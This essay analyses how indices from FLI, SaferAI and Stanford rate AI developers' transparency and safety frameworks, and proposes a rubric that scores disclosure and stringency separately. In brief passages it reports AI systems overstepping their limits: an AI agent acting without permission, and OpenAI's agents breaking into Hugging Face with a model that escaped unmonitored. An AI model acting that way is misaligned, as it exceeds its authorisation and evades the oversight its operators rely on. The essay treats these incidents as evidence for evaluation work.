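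Wan and colleagues also found companies that had stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs published the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. About half of the developers now disclose all the stages of building their model, fewer than in earlier editions, and the wording of that question has not changed since 2023. These examples show a real loss of openness but not its size, and nine unchanged indicators are too few for a reliable estimate like the one RDR made in 2020.

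A second edition with the 2025 questions would help show whether the index influences developers. None had appeared by July 2026, when Stanford CRFM still presented the December 2025 edition as the latest. (Some references to a 2026 index are to Wan and colleagues' 2026 journal paper on the 2025 edition.) The EU's AI Act may also make the next results hard to interpret. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to begin in August 2026. In 2025, developers averaged only 15 percent on questions about the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, so the law could raise scores even if the index has no influence.

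### High scores and risky models

IBM scored 95 in 2025, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46 (43 in one passage of the paper), Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about training data and safeguards before they build a product on a model. IBM disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build.

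IBM is the most open of the 13 developers, but the table doesn't show that its model is the safest or its precautions the strongest. Only ten of the 100 indicators belong to the groups on risks and on safeguards built into the model, although a few others, such as those on reporting incidents, also relate to safety.

The answers to individual questions are more useful here than the totals. Nine developers listed the risks they considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards work, and only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat a risk evaluation.

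Seven developers disclose risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which they would hold back a model or screen it further. These thresholds are central to a safety framework, but the index gives one point for disclosing them and has no indicator for how cautious they are. A developer that would hold back a model only when a catastrophe was almost certain could earn the same point as one that would do so at the first sign of danger.

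## How do ratings of AI safety practice differ from these indices?

Two ratings assess AI developers' safety more directly than the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts read evidence on each company and give it letter grades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 safety frameworks for SaferAI, a research non-profit, by a method much closer to RDR's and CHRB's. The AI Safety Index's experts can consider lawsuits, weak thresholds and abandoned promises, but readers can't trace how they reached a grade. SaferAI's scores are easier to trace but leave out everything a company does outside its framework.

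### Seven experts and 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies from the United States, China and Europe. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety concerns whether a company could keep control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

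Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance give each company one grade per domain rather than scoring individual indicators. Each expert reads the evidence for the domains that suit their expertise and decides how much each indicator matters. FLI converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. It publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential.

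| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

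FLI appears to round down, since it gave Anthropic's 2.66 a C+ (2.3) although the score is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one passage of the report gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its total would have risen by 0.03, enough to change its overall grade. As with CHRB, it is safer to rely on broad bands than on small differences.

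### What do expert grades gain and lose?

Experts can judge the quality of a policy, which RDR's elements often can't measure. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. The company would get full credit on an element based on whether it had such a group, but FLI's reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the group. They also called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about releasing the model.

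The experts also look at work companies have actually done. The risk assessment domain covers the tests companies ran on their current flagship models. One finding was that no company had run a controlled trial of how much its model helps people cause harm.

The drawback is that nobody outside the panel can reproduce a grade. FLI gives reviewers a written scale for each domain, and an F for safety frameworks means "No credible framework". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, one step below xAI, which does have a framework. Reviewers had given Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for their safety teams, which may be fair but doesn't follow from the scale.

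National law also affected the grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese developers tend to follow laws and official standards while American ones publish voluntary commitments. According to FLI, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect this regulatory environment. RDR generally gives a company no credit for a legal duty until the company publishes how it meets it. FLI's approach is probably fairer to companies that had little reason to write a voluntary policy, but its grades partly measure the government's work.

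FLI weights its six domains equally, so the four indicators on safety frameworks together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If FLI weighted indicators equally, as RDR does, information sharing would make up 27 percent of the total and safety frameworks 11 percent, instead of about 17 percent each. CHRB similarly uses fixed weights for its themes. Within an FLI domain, however, one reviewer may base a grade mostly on audits and another mostly on thresholds, and readers see only the average.

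Editions of FLI's index are hard to compare. The latest kept 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition and added two, on safety incidents and on military use of AI. One reviewer also joined the panel. When RDR added indicators in 2020, it could remove them and recalculate, but FLI can't do this because it has no scores for individual indicators. Between the two FLI editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It had stopped answering FLI's survey, and it got an F in the domain with the two new indicators. The published figures don't show how much of the fall came from the survey, the new indicators, or changes in xAI's safety work.

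Reviewers' own views probably affect their grades more than a researcher's views affect answers to narrow questions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but some are outspoken critics of the industry. On the index's website, FLI quotes one of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calling companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". He may well be right, but individual grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether the critics graded more harshly than the other reviewers.

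### Survey answers as evidence

On 20 April 2026, FLI sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. FLI publishes the answers in full, and in this respect the survey resembles the company reports behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The survey produced evidence that a search of company websites would have missed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind shared its internal one through the survey. RDR and CHRB would have given that policy no credit until the company published it, whereas FLI's reviewers could consider whether it protected staff.

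A survey answer is weaker than a published policy because it describes what the company does without committing it to anything. FLI acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

FLI also counts taking part in its survey as one of the ten indicators on information sharing, whereas CHRB gave Macy's no points for offering to talk. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, scoring an A rather than an F on this one would raise the domain score by 0.4 and the overall score by about 0.07. That is a small difference, but xAI was only 0.05 short of a D-. The indicator gives companies a reason to provide useful answers, but it also means they can lose marks for refusing to deal with FLI, which doesn't show that they are unsafe.

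Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject the ban and still take good precautions. RDR and CHRB also ask for commitments, but base them mostly on the UN Guiding Principles. AI policy has no comparable agreement, so FLI has to rely more on its own views about what a responsible company should support.

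FLI does not describe a stage at which companies see draft grades or correct the evidence. Omitting this stage avoids the inflated grades that can result when companies point out only the errors that hurt them. However, roughly one in seven objections succeeded in the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, so FLI's evidence probably contains some mistakes that the companies could have caught.

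### Should a company's record count?

The current harms domain covers how models perform on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and what has happened in use. Reviewers gave xAI an F after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. They noted that OpenAI did well on benchmarks but was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a user who died by suicide. The lawsuit alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. Reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with properly handling an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

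FLI's new indicator covers both incidents and the company's response to them. The nearest precedent is CHRB's theme on serious allegations, which scores only the response. FLI's report gives no severity thresholds like CHRB's. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for a reported link between the company's model and a strike on a school in Iran, although Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the system had been used. CHRB's researchers would have checked whether Anthropic had answered the allegation, investigated it and offered a remedy, whereas FLI's reviewers could lower the grade because of the reported link itself.

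Including incidents makes it harder for a company to get a good grade through policies alone, an advantage over RDR and the shortened CHRB ranking. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will face more lawsuits than one with few, even if its product is no more dangerous. FLI has no rule like CHRB's for companies without an allegation, and its reviewers disagreed about how to assess such companies. When they found no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, some thought there was too little to assess, while others noted the absence of incidents.

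### Four weakened promises to pause

FLI's reviewers faulted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, it promises delays only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on several developers, and that it could be counterproductive for one company to adopt strict measures regardless of what the others did.

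OpenAI had earlier promised to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. One reviewer thought Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and Meta had also backtracked.

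An index that scores only current documents may miss such a change, depending on what it asks. Suppose a developer replaces one invented sentence with another:

- Old: "If a model reaches the danger level, we will stop training it until our safeguards meet this policy's standard."
- New: "If a model reaches the danger level, we may delay it, unless a competitor has released a similar model."

RDR has no elements on this subject, but the first two rows show how elements in its style would work. The scores in the third row are also illustrative.

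| Test | Old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company disclose what it will do at the danger level? | 100 | 100 |
| Does the company commit to stop training until safeguards are in place? | 100 | 0 |
| SaferAI-style criterion on pausing | 75% | 25% |
| Experts who see both sentences | Their judgement | Their judgement, including of the retreat |

The commitment element detects when a company withdraws a promise, just as Ranking Digital Rights found that Vodafone had made no promise about data breaches, but the disclosure element doesn't. Neither element distinguishes a company that withdrew a promise from one that never made it.

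FLI's evidence file quotes Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier wording beside the current text, so its reviewers could see what had changed. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic still has the best grade for its framework, and its overall grade is C+, the same as in December. The reviewers may have marked it down for the pledge and up for something else. The retreat is therefore much clearer in their comments than in the grades.

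It is also debatable how heavily a rater should penalise a company for retreating from a pledge. If breaking a pledge is penalised more than never making one, a developer that might need to change its policy has a reason to promise less from the start. But without an extra penalty for withdrawal, a company can get credit for a pledge while it is easy to keep and drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Reviewers also worried that once several frameworks allow exceptions based on competitors' behaviour, one company's lower standard can be used to justify another's.

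### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI's rating covers all 12 companies that had published safety frameworks after pledging to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and others published in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos also co-wrote the rating, so SaferAI is largely applying a standard that its own people helped to write.

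Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers wanted to distinguish a framework that ignores a subject from one that barely mentions it. This scale is finer than RDR's three levels but more open to dispute, since "partially addressed" earns 25 percent and "moderately addressed" earns 50.

For SaferAI's ratings, one researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency and discussed them until few disagreements remained. Like RDR and CHRB, SaferAI doesn't report how often independent scorers would agree. But it publishes a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them.

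The results were low:

| Company | Total | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational, whereas RDR tries to set goals that companies can reach. To show what is feasible now, Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would get 54 percent, three times the median of 18. The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75 percent and the median 20. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an executive responsible for its policy, but eight companies scored zero. The peer ceiling is useful for answering companies that call the standard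 unrealistic, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

### What counts against a framework?

SaferAI gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". CHRB also accepts some verbs and treats others as insufficient, but it uses this rule only to decide whether a commitment exists, while SaferAI can lower the score by degrees.

Two companies changed their frameworks during the research, so SaferAI could apply the same criteria to both versions, and the following changes all lowered scores. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted information and "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, through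 new tests and revised threat models. In the next version, it said that it "may" do so if it considered this necessary, and it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

Scores based on criteria can fall when a company weakens its policy's wording, if the rater keeps the criteria fixed and marks down wording that leaves the company discretion. But the effect on the total is small. A criterion of average weight is worth about 1.5 points out of 100, so a drop from 75 to 25 percent on that criterion lowers the total by less than one point. Abandoning a pledge to pause could lower the total no more than failing to describe a minor procedure, unless the rater gives the pledge extra weight.

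SaferAI's paper is also partly out of date. Its 34 percent score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the policy, which the company has since replaced with a third version that removed the unilateral pause commitment. FLI reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

SaferAI rates only the frameworks, not research papers or the model cards that developers publish with new models. This helps smaller companies that publish little else. It also explains why Meta, which had described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, scored one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at a wider range of safety work, had scored Google DeepMind at 20 percent and Meta at 5 percent.

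Like RDR and CHRB, these ratings are limited because they give companies credit for well-worded policies whether or not the companies follow them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising in its framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they assess whether processes exist, not their quality, so a company could score well even if its thresholds are far too high.

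The paper describes no stage at which companies comment on draft scores. However, SaferAI helped G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates that came third, write its framework. The researchers disclose this help, and readers can check the scores against the quotations, but the connection is closer than any created by the feedback procedures at RDR or CHRB. A rater that helps write a policy will naturally recommend what it looks for when scoring.

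FLI took its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, but FLI's own reviewers gave the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second in both ratings. Because both raters looked for the same things, this agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

### Earlier rubrics and older promises

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had proposed a simpler way to grade frameworks when only four companies had published them. The rubric has seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. Stelling and colleagues report that Alaga's team did not apply it to any company, so there are no results or company responses to compare. A criterion as broad as robustness leaves most of the grade to the grader's judgment, as FLI's domain grades do. SaferAI developed its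 65 criteria partly to specify what a company would have to write to earn a good grade.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) takes a different approach, scoring AI developers against commitments they had already made to the American government. A company can hardly object to a standard it accepted itself, but the standard is only as demanding as the original commitments.

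### Which features did the AI raters take over?

In the table, "documented" means that the raters acknowledge taking a feature from RDR or CHRB. "Resemblance" means only that they do something similar. FLI's report names neither index in its related work or bibliography, nor does SaferAI's discussion of related work. FLI does list the Foundation Model Transparency Index among the projects that inspired or complement its own, so RDR may have influenced FLI indirectly.

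| Feature of RDR or CHRB | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small questions that add up to a score | Documented, from RDR | Absent: one grade per domain | Resemblance |
| Partial credit on a question | Absent | Absent: indicators have no scores | Resemblance, with seven levels |
| Fixed weights | Resemblance | Resemblance between domains, absent within them | Resemblance |
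| Credit only for public documents | Resemblance | Absent: survey answers count, but FLI publishes them | Resemblance, limited to the framework |
| Less credit for soft wording | Resemblance | Absent as a rule: reviewers decide | Resemblance |
| Companies comment on draft results | Resemblance | Absent from the described method | Absent from the described method |
| Scoring of responses to serious harm | Absent | Resemblance, but incidents count too | Absent |
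| Published evidence for each score | Resemblance | Resemblance for evidence, absent for individual grades | Resemblance |
| Separate score for unchanged questions after a revision | Absent | Absent | Absent: SaferAI plans to keep its method fixed |

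## Which features should a rating of AI safety frameworks adopt?

A rater of AI safety frameworks should copy most of Ranking Digital Rights' procedure but publish two scores, one for how clearly a company explains its policy and one for how much the policy requires.

### Scoring one clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets several capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automating AI research met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. According to a footnote, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally produce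 a ninefold gain in a year, they would instead produce a gain of about 81 times.

At this threshold Anthropic plans five safeguards:

- research projects on much stronger security
- complete logs of its AI development, which it will search for threats
- systematic tests of how its Claude models behave
- an internal team that is better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- Risk Reports, its public assessments of the dangers of its models, with outside review

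Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match them and to delay until it does.

The rubric below is an illustration. It applies RDR's scale to eight questions that no rater has used.

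| Does the company clearly disclose... | What the policy contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the threshold? | Two alternative conditions, with a worked example | Yes: 100 |
| who decides whether it has reached it? | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the Risk Report, which must discuss this | Yes: 100 |
| the required safeguards? | Five, with some detail on each | Yes: 100 |
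| the deadline for them? | None | No: 0 |
| the exceptions? | The conditions about competitors | Yes: 100 |
| who may grant an exception? | The board and a trust must approve some decisions that rely on comparisons with competitors, but the policy doesn't name who decides that the lead is gone | Partial: 50 |
| outside review? | At least one qualified reviewer, who publishes comments | Yes: 100 |
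| when it will tell the public? | Risk Reports every three to six months, sooner for some models, but no duty to announce a crossing when it happens | Partial: 50 |

The score is (5 × 100 + 2 × 50 + 0) ÷ 8 = 75.

Some of these answers are disputable. A strict researcher could give only a "partial" on the question of who decides, because the threshold itself refers to the company as a whole. That would lower the score to 68.75. The score would rise to 81.25 if a more generous researcher counted the target dates in a separate roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

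Suppose that Anthropic replaced its conditions about competitors with this invented sentence: "If another developer goes ahead with a comparable model, our chief executive may suspend these safeguards and end any delay." The policy would still score 100 on the question about exceptions, and it would now score 100 on the question about who may grant them, because the sentence names the person. The overall score would become 650 ÷ 8 = 81.25, so the company would gain six points by allowing its chief executive to set its commitments aside.

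Raters can detect the change with a question on stringency: must the company put its safeguards in place, and wait until it has, whatever its competitors do? Anthropic's current policy scores "partial" because the company plans the five safeguards regardless of other companies but promises to wait only under certain conditions. With the invented exception, the policy scores "no".

| | Disclosure, eight questions | Stringency, one question | Average of all nine |
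|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 75 | 50 | 72.2 |
| With the invented exception | 81.25 | 0 | 72.2 |

A rater that averaged all nine answers would report no change at all, which is why the two scores should stay apart.

Real policies differ on this question too. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place, so it would probably have scored higher than the current version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's exception for a competitor's high-risk release applies only if overall risk does not increase. That is stricter than the invented sentence, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition.

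### Published questions, with evidence for each answer

Anyone who disagrees with the score of 75 can find the answer they dispute and recalculate the total. Nobody can do this with the Future of Life Institute's domain grades, so other raters should publish the evidence for each score, as SaferAI does.

Asking nine questions about each of the 12 frameworks that SaferAI scored would produce 108 answers. That is few enough for two people to score every framework without seeing each other's answers and publish how often they agreed, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does.

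Fixed questions can miss problems that an expert would notice. None of the eight questions would have covered the Future of Life Institute reviewers' complaint that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. Experts should therefore add comments beside the score without changing it, and a good comment can become a question in the next edition. Companies will also write their policies to score well on the questions. Anthropic could score 100 on deadlines by promising the safeguards within ten years, so the stringency questions need to cover the length of a deadline as well as exceptions.

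### Which documents should count?

The public-documents rule is harder to defend for AI than for human rights, because so much of the evidence is held inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold on automated research. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, then spent 11 weeks examining internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

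METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using its own AI. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Five days after the review, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A document on the company's newest model, dated one day before the filing, had stated that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

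None of this is in the policy, but METR's review and the filing are public. A rater can use them without breaking the rule, as long as it accepts legal filings and documents by outsiders. If a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, the rater should note this next to the answer. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and a rater could give credit for that right.

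The rule does disadvantage a company that shows its secrets to a competent reviewer who publishes nothing. That seems acceptable, because outsiders can't tell such a company from one that has shown nobody anything.

A rater also has to decide which of a company's texts count as policy. OpenAI's main safety framework is its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit new laws. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), a blog post from November, describes further measures, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

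SaferAI considers only frameworks, so it would leave out a post in which a company describes its current practice. Counting the post as policy would let the company earn credit for a practice it can drop without amending anything. RDR had this problem with Google's post on encryption, which it stopped crediting once the post was out of date. It is probably best to base the scores for disclosure and stringency on the documents a company adopts as policy, and to use posts as evidence of what it does.

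### A cutoff for texts that change every month

An announced cutoff date treats all companies alike, but RDR's timetable would be far too slow for safety frameworks. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 134 days, on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. RDR published its latest edition almost ten months after its cutoff. With that delay, a rating of the February version would have come out in mid-December, after four newer versions and after Anthropic had declared the threshold met.

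OpenAI's framework has been no more stable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its AI agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July.

A rater could publish scores for 12 short frameworks within two months of the cutoff, though this would leave less time for checking. It should also reread every framework in the week of publication and note any changes beside the scores, without altering the ranking. A company could strengthen its framework for the announced cutoff and weaken it later. RDR can miss such a change for years, but a rater that rereads the frameworks every month would catch it.

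### What part should developers play?

Raters should let companies check draft results, which neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI appears to do. A wrong answer matters more with nine questions than with 100, and in the rubric above, one mistaken "no" lowers the score by 12.5 points.

Companies reviewing a draft will correct only the errors that lower their scores, so the rater could also send the draft to two outside specialists and ask them to look for overly generous answers. The rater should accept only documents from before the cutoff. CHRB lets companies publish new policies after seeing a draft, and the public did gain some new policies this way. But an AI developer could add a deadline to its framework in an afternoon, while the logs and tests the framework describes take months to build.

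Companies should get no points for cooperating with the rater. Five of the ten indicators in the Future of Life Institute's information-sharing domain are about voluntary commitments, and one of those five is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The argument for giving this credit is practical, since developers are free to ignore a rater, and only five of the nine answered in 2026 even with credit on offer.

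A rater can keep the survey, publish the answers and give credit for what they contain. A company that refuses to answer earns nothing for practices that aren't public. That already gives companies a reason to reply, so a separate mark for replying only makes the score harder to interpret. The rater can instead list who answered in a column next to the ranking.

### A third score, for conduct

So far the rubric scores only the text of the frameworks. Anthropic's five planned safeguards illustrate how companies' conduct could be scored too, and how patchy the evidence would be.

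| Planned safeguard | Public evidence | Whose account? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Risk Reports | METR published a review of the section on automated research in November 2026 | The reviewer's |
| Breaking its own safeguards | Anthropic reports that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of a target of 1 January 2027 | The company's |
| Security research projects | Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them, while the policy calls for completing them | The company's |

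The second row comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic compared an automated system's findings with those of outsiders in paid contests between April and September. The contests tested Anthropic's safeguards on biological weapons, so the result is little evidence about other misuse. The comparison is specific enough for an outside reviewer to check, unlike most corporate safety claims.

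A rater could give full credit for something that an outsider confirms, half credit for a detailed account from the company, and none for a bare claim. If the rater finds no evidence on an item, it should leave that item out of the average and report how many items it could score. CHRB's rule of filling such gaps with a company's other scores would give a company credit for good conduct because it had written good policies.

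For now, this is mostly another score for text, since two of the three rows depend on Anthropic's own account. Outside events also provide evidence. According to The Next Web, OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach, which no one could have learned from reading its framework. Such evidence will make companies look worse if they attract more scrutiny or investigate themselves more thoroughly, so the conduct score should never be merged with the others, and readers should use it with more caution.

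### Old versions and old scores

A rater needs a policy's earlier text to see that a company has withdrawn a promise. Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes how RDR captures and files the policies active on its cutoff date. RDR also keeps datasets for every edition since 2015.

Some developers keep their own archives. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its policy since 2023 and provides redlines, which mark each change, for several of them. This is very good practice, but the list has no redline for version 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Marking up a complete rewrite may have been pointless, so someone else should compare version 3.0 with the previous version question by question.

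Company summaries don't replace that comparison either. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold on automated research so that it does not count as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would have been otherwise. Anthropic openly explained the change, reasoning that steady progress might simply continue. But the change made the threshold harder to reach in that one situation, four months before the company declared the threshold met. Anthropic scores 100 on the disclosure question both before and after the change.

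The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its latest model did not cross this threshold, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy. The July version has no threshold at that level, though it suggests that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

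Archiving policies is easy, but reviewing the recorded changes takes time. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that saves snapshots of company policies with a digital fingerprint for each, logged a new version of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on 11 August because the page featured a different article. A person therefore has to read each alert, which is feasible for a dozen companies.

Archives also make it possible to improve on RDR's comparisons. A rater of frameworks should keep a core set of questions unchanged when it revises the others, so that it can compare scores across the revision as RDR did in 2020. Frameworks are short enough that the rater can also score old versions on new questions. A rater that added the stringency question in 2027 could answer it for every version of every framework since 2023.

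Companies could reasonably complain that nobody had asked them that question in 2023, so the rater should publish such results as a history of the texts and leave the old rankings unchanged. A constant score can also mislead as models become more capable, because safeguards that were adequate for a weak model may be inadequate for a strong one.

### Where the precedents fit badly

RDR and CHRB assume that each company can be judged by itself. A clothing company's promise to its suppliers' workers, for example, still holds if a rival drops the same promise. But some AI safety frameworks contain commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on its lead, and OpenAI's requirements can change after a competitor's release. One developer's weaker safeguards can therefore reduce what another has to do, even if neither company changes the text of its framework. A rater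 should check whether such a condition currently applies and who decides that it does.

A rating of AI developers would also cover far fewer companies than CHRB does. A 36-point fall at one company moves CHRB's average by less than half a point, because the average covers about 100 companies, but the same fall would move an average of 12 developers by three points. Industry averages and exact ranks are therefore of little use here, and raters would do better to emphasise each company's answers and how they have changed. Few specialists understand the subject well enough to score it, and some of them help developers write their frameworks, as SaferAI did for G42. Raters should publish these ties and keep the people involved from scoring that company.

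Sensitive details are harder to protect in AI safety reporting than in human rights reporting. A mining company can obscure them by combining results across sites, but a developer with one leading model cannot, and a precise account of how testers bypassed its safeguards could help an attacker. RDR asks only whether an assessment exists and what it covers, and a rating of AI safety frameworks should treat that rule as a minimum.

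Anthropic's policy sets a better example. The company promises to acknowledge each redaction, and outside reviewers see a nearly complete text and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. However, this review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model past the threshold on automated research and the redactions are significant. The company's leaders or the trust decide whether they are significant. A rater should ask about that decision as well as the review.

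### What could take the place of the UN Guiding Principles?

RDR and CHRB can point to a UN standard when a company calls their questions arbitrary, but raters of AI developers have no comparable standard.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the best basis so far for a rating's questions. It is connected to a law, several leading developers have signed it, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to show how its practices fit the Code. A rater could turn each safety commitment into a question, and companies that had signed could hardly object. Those questions would be more useful than asking only whether a company has signed, an indicator the Future of Life Institute includes under voluntary commitments.

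The Code has less authority than the Guiding Principles because it comes from one jurisdiction, and a developer that doesn't sell in Europe has little reason to follow it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. A rating based on such rules therefore partly measures companies against practices they already had. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so a score based on the Code alone would also miss differences among the more careful companies.

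Developers have begun to propose standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan by OpenAI's leaders that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before a model passed a shared capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The plan also leaves open who would enforce the limits. A rater could draw questions from the plan but could not yet use it as a standard.

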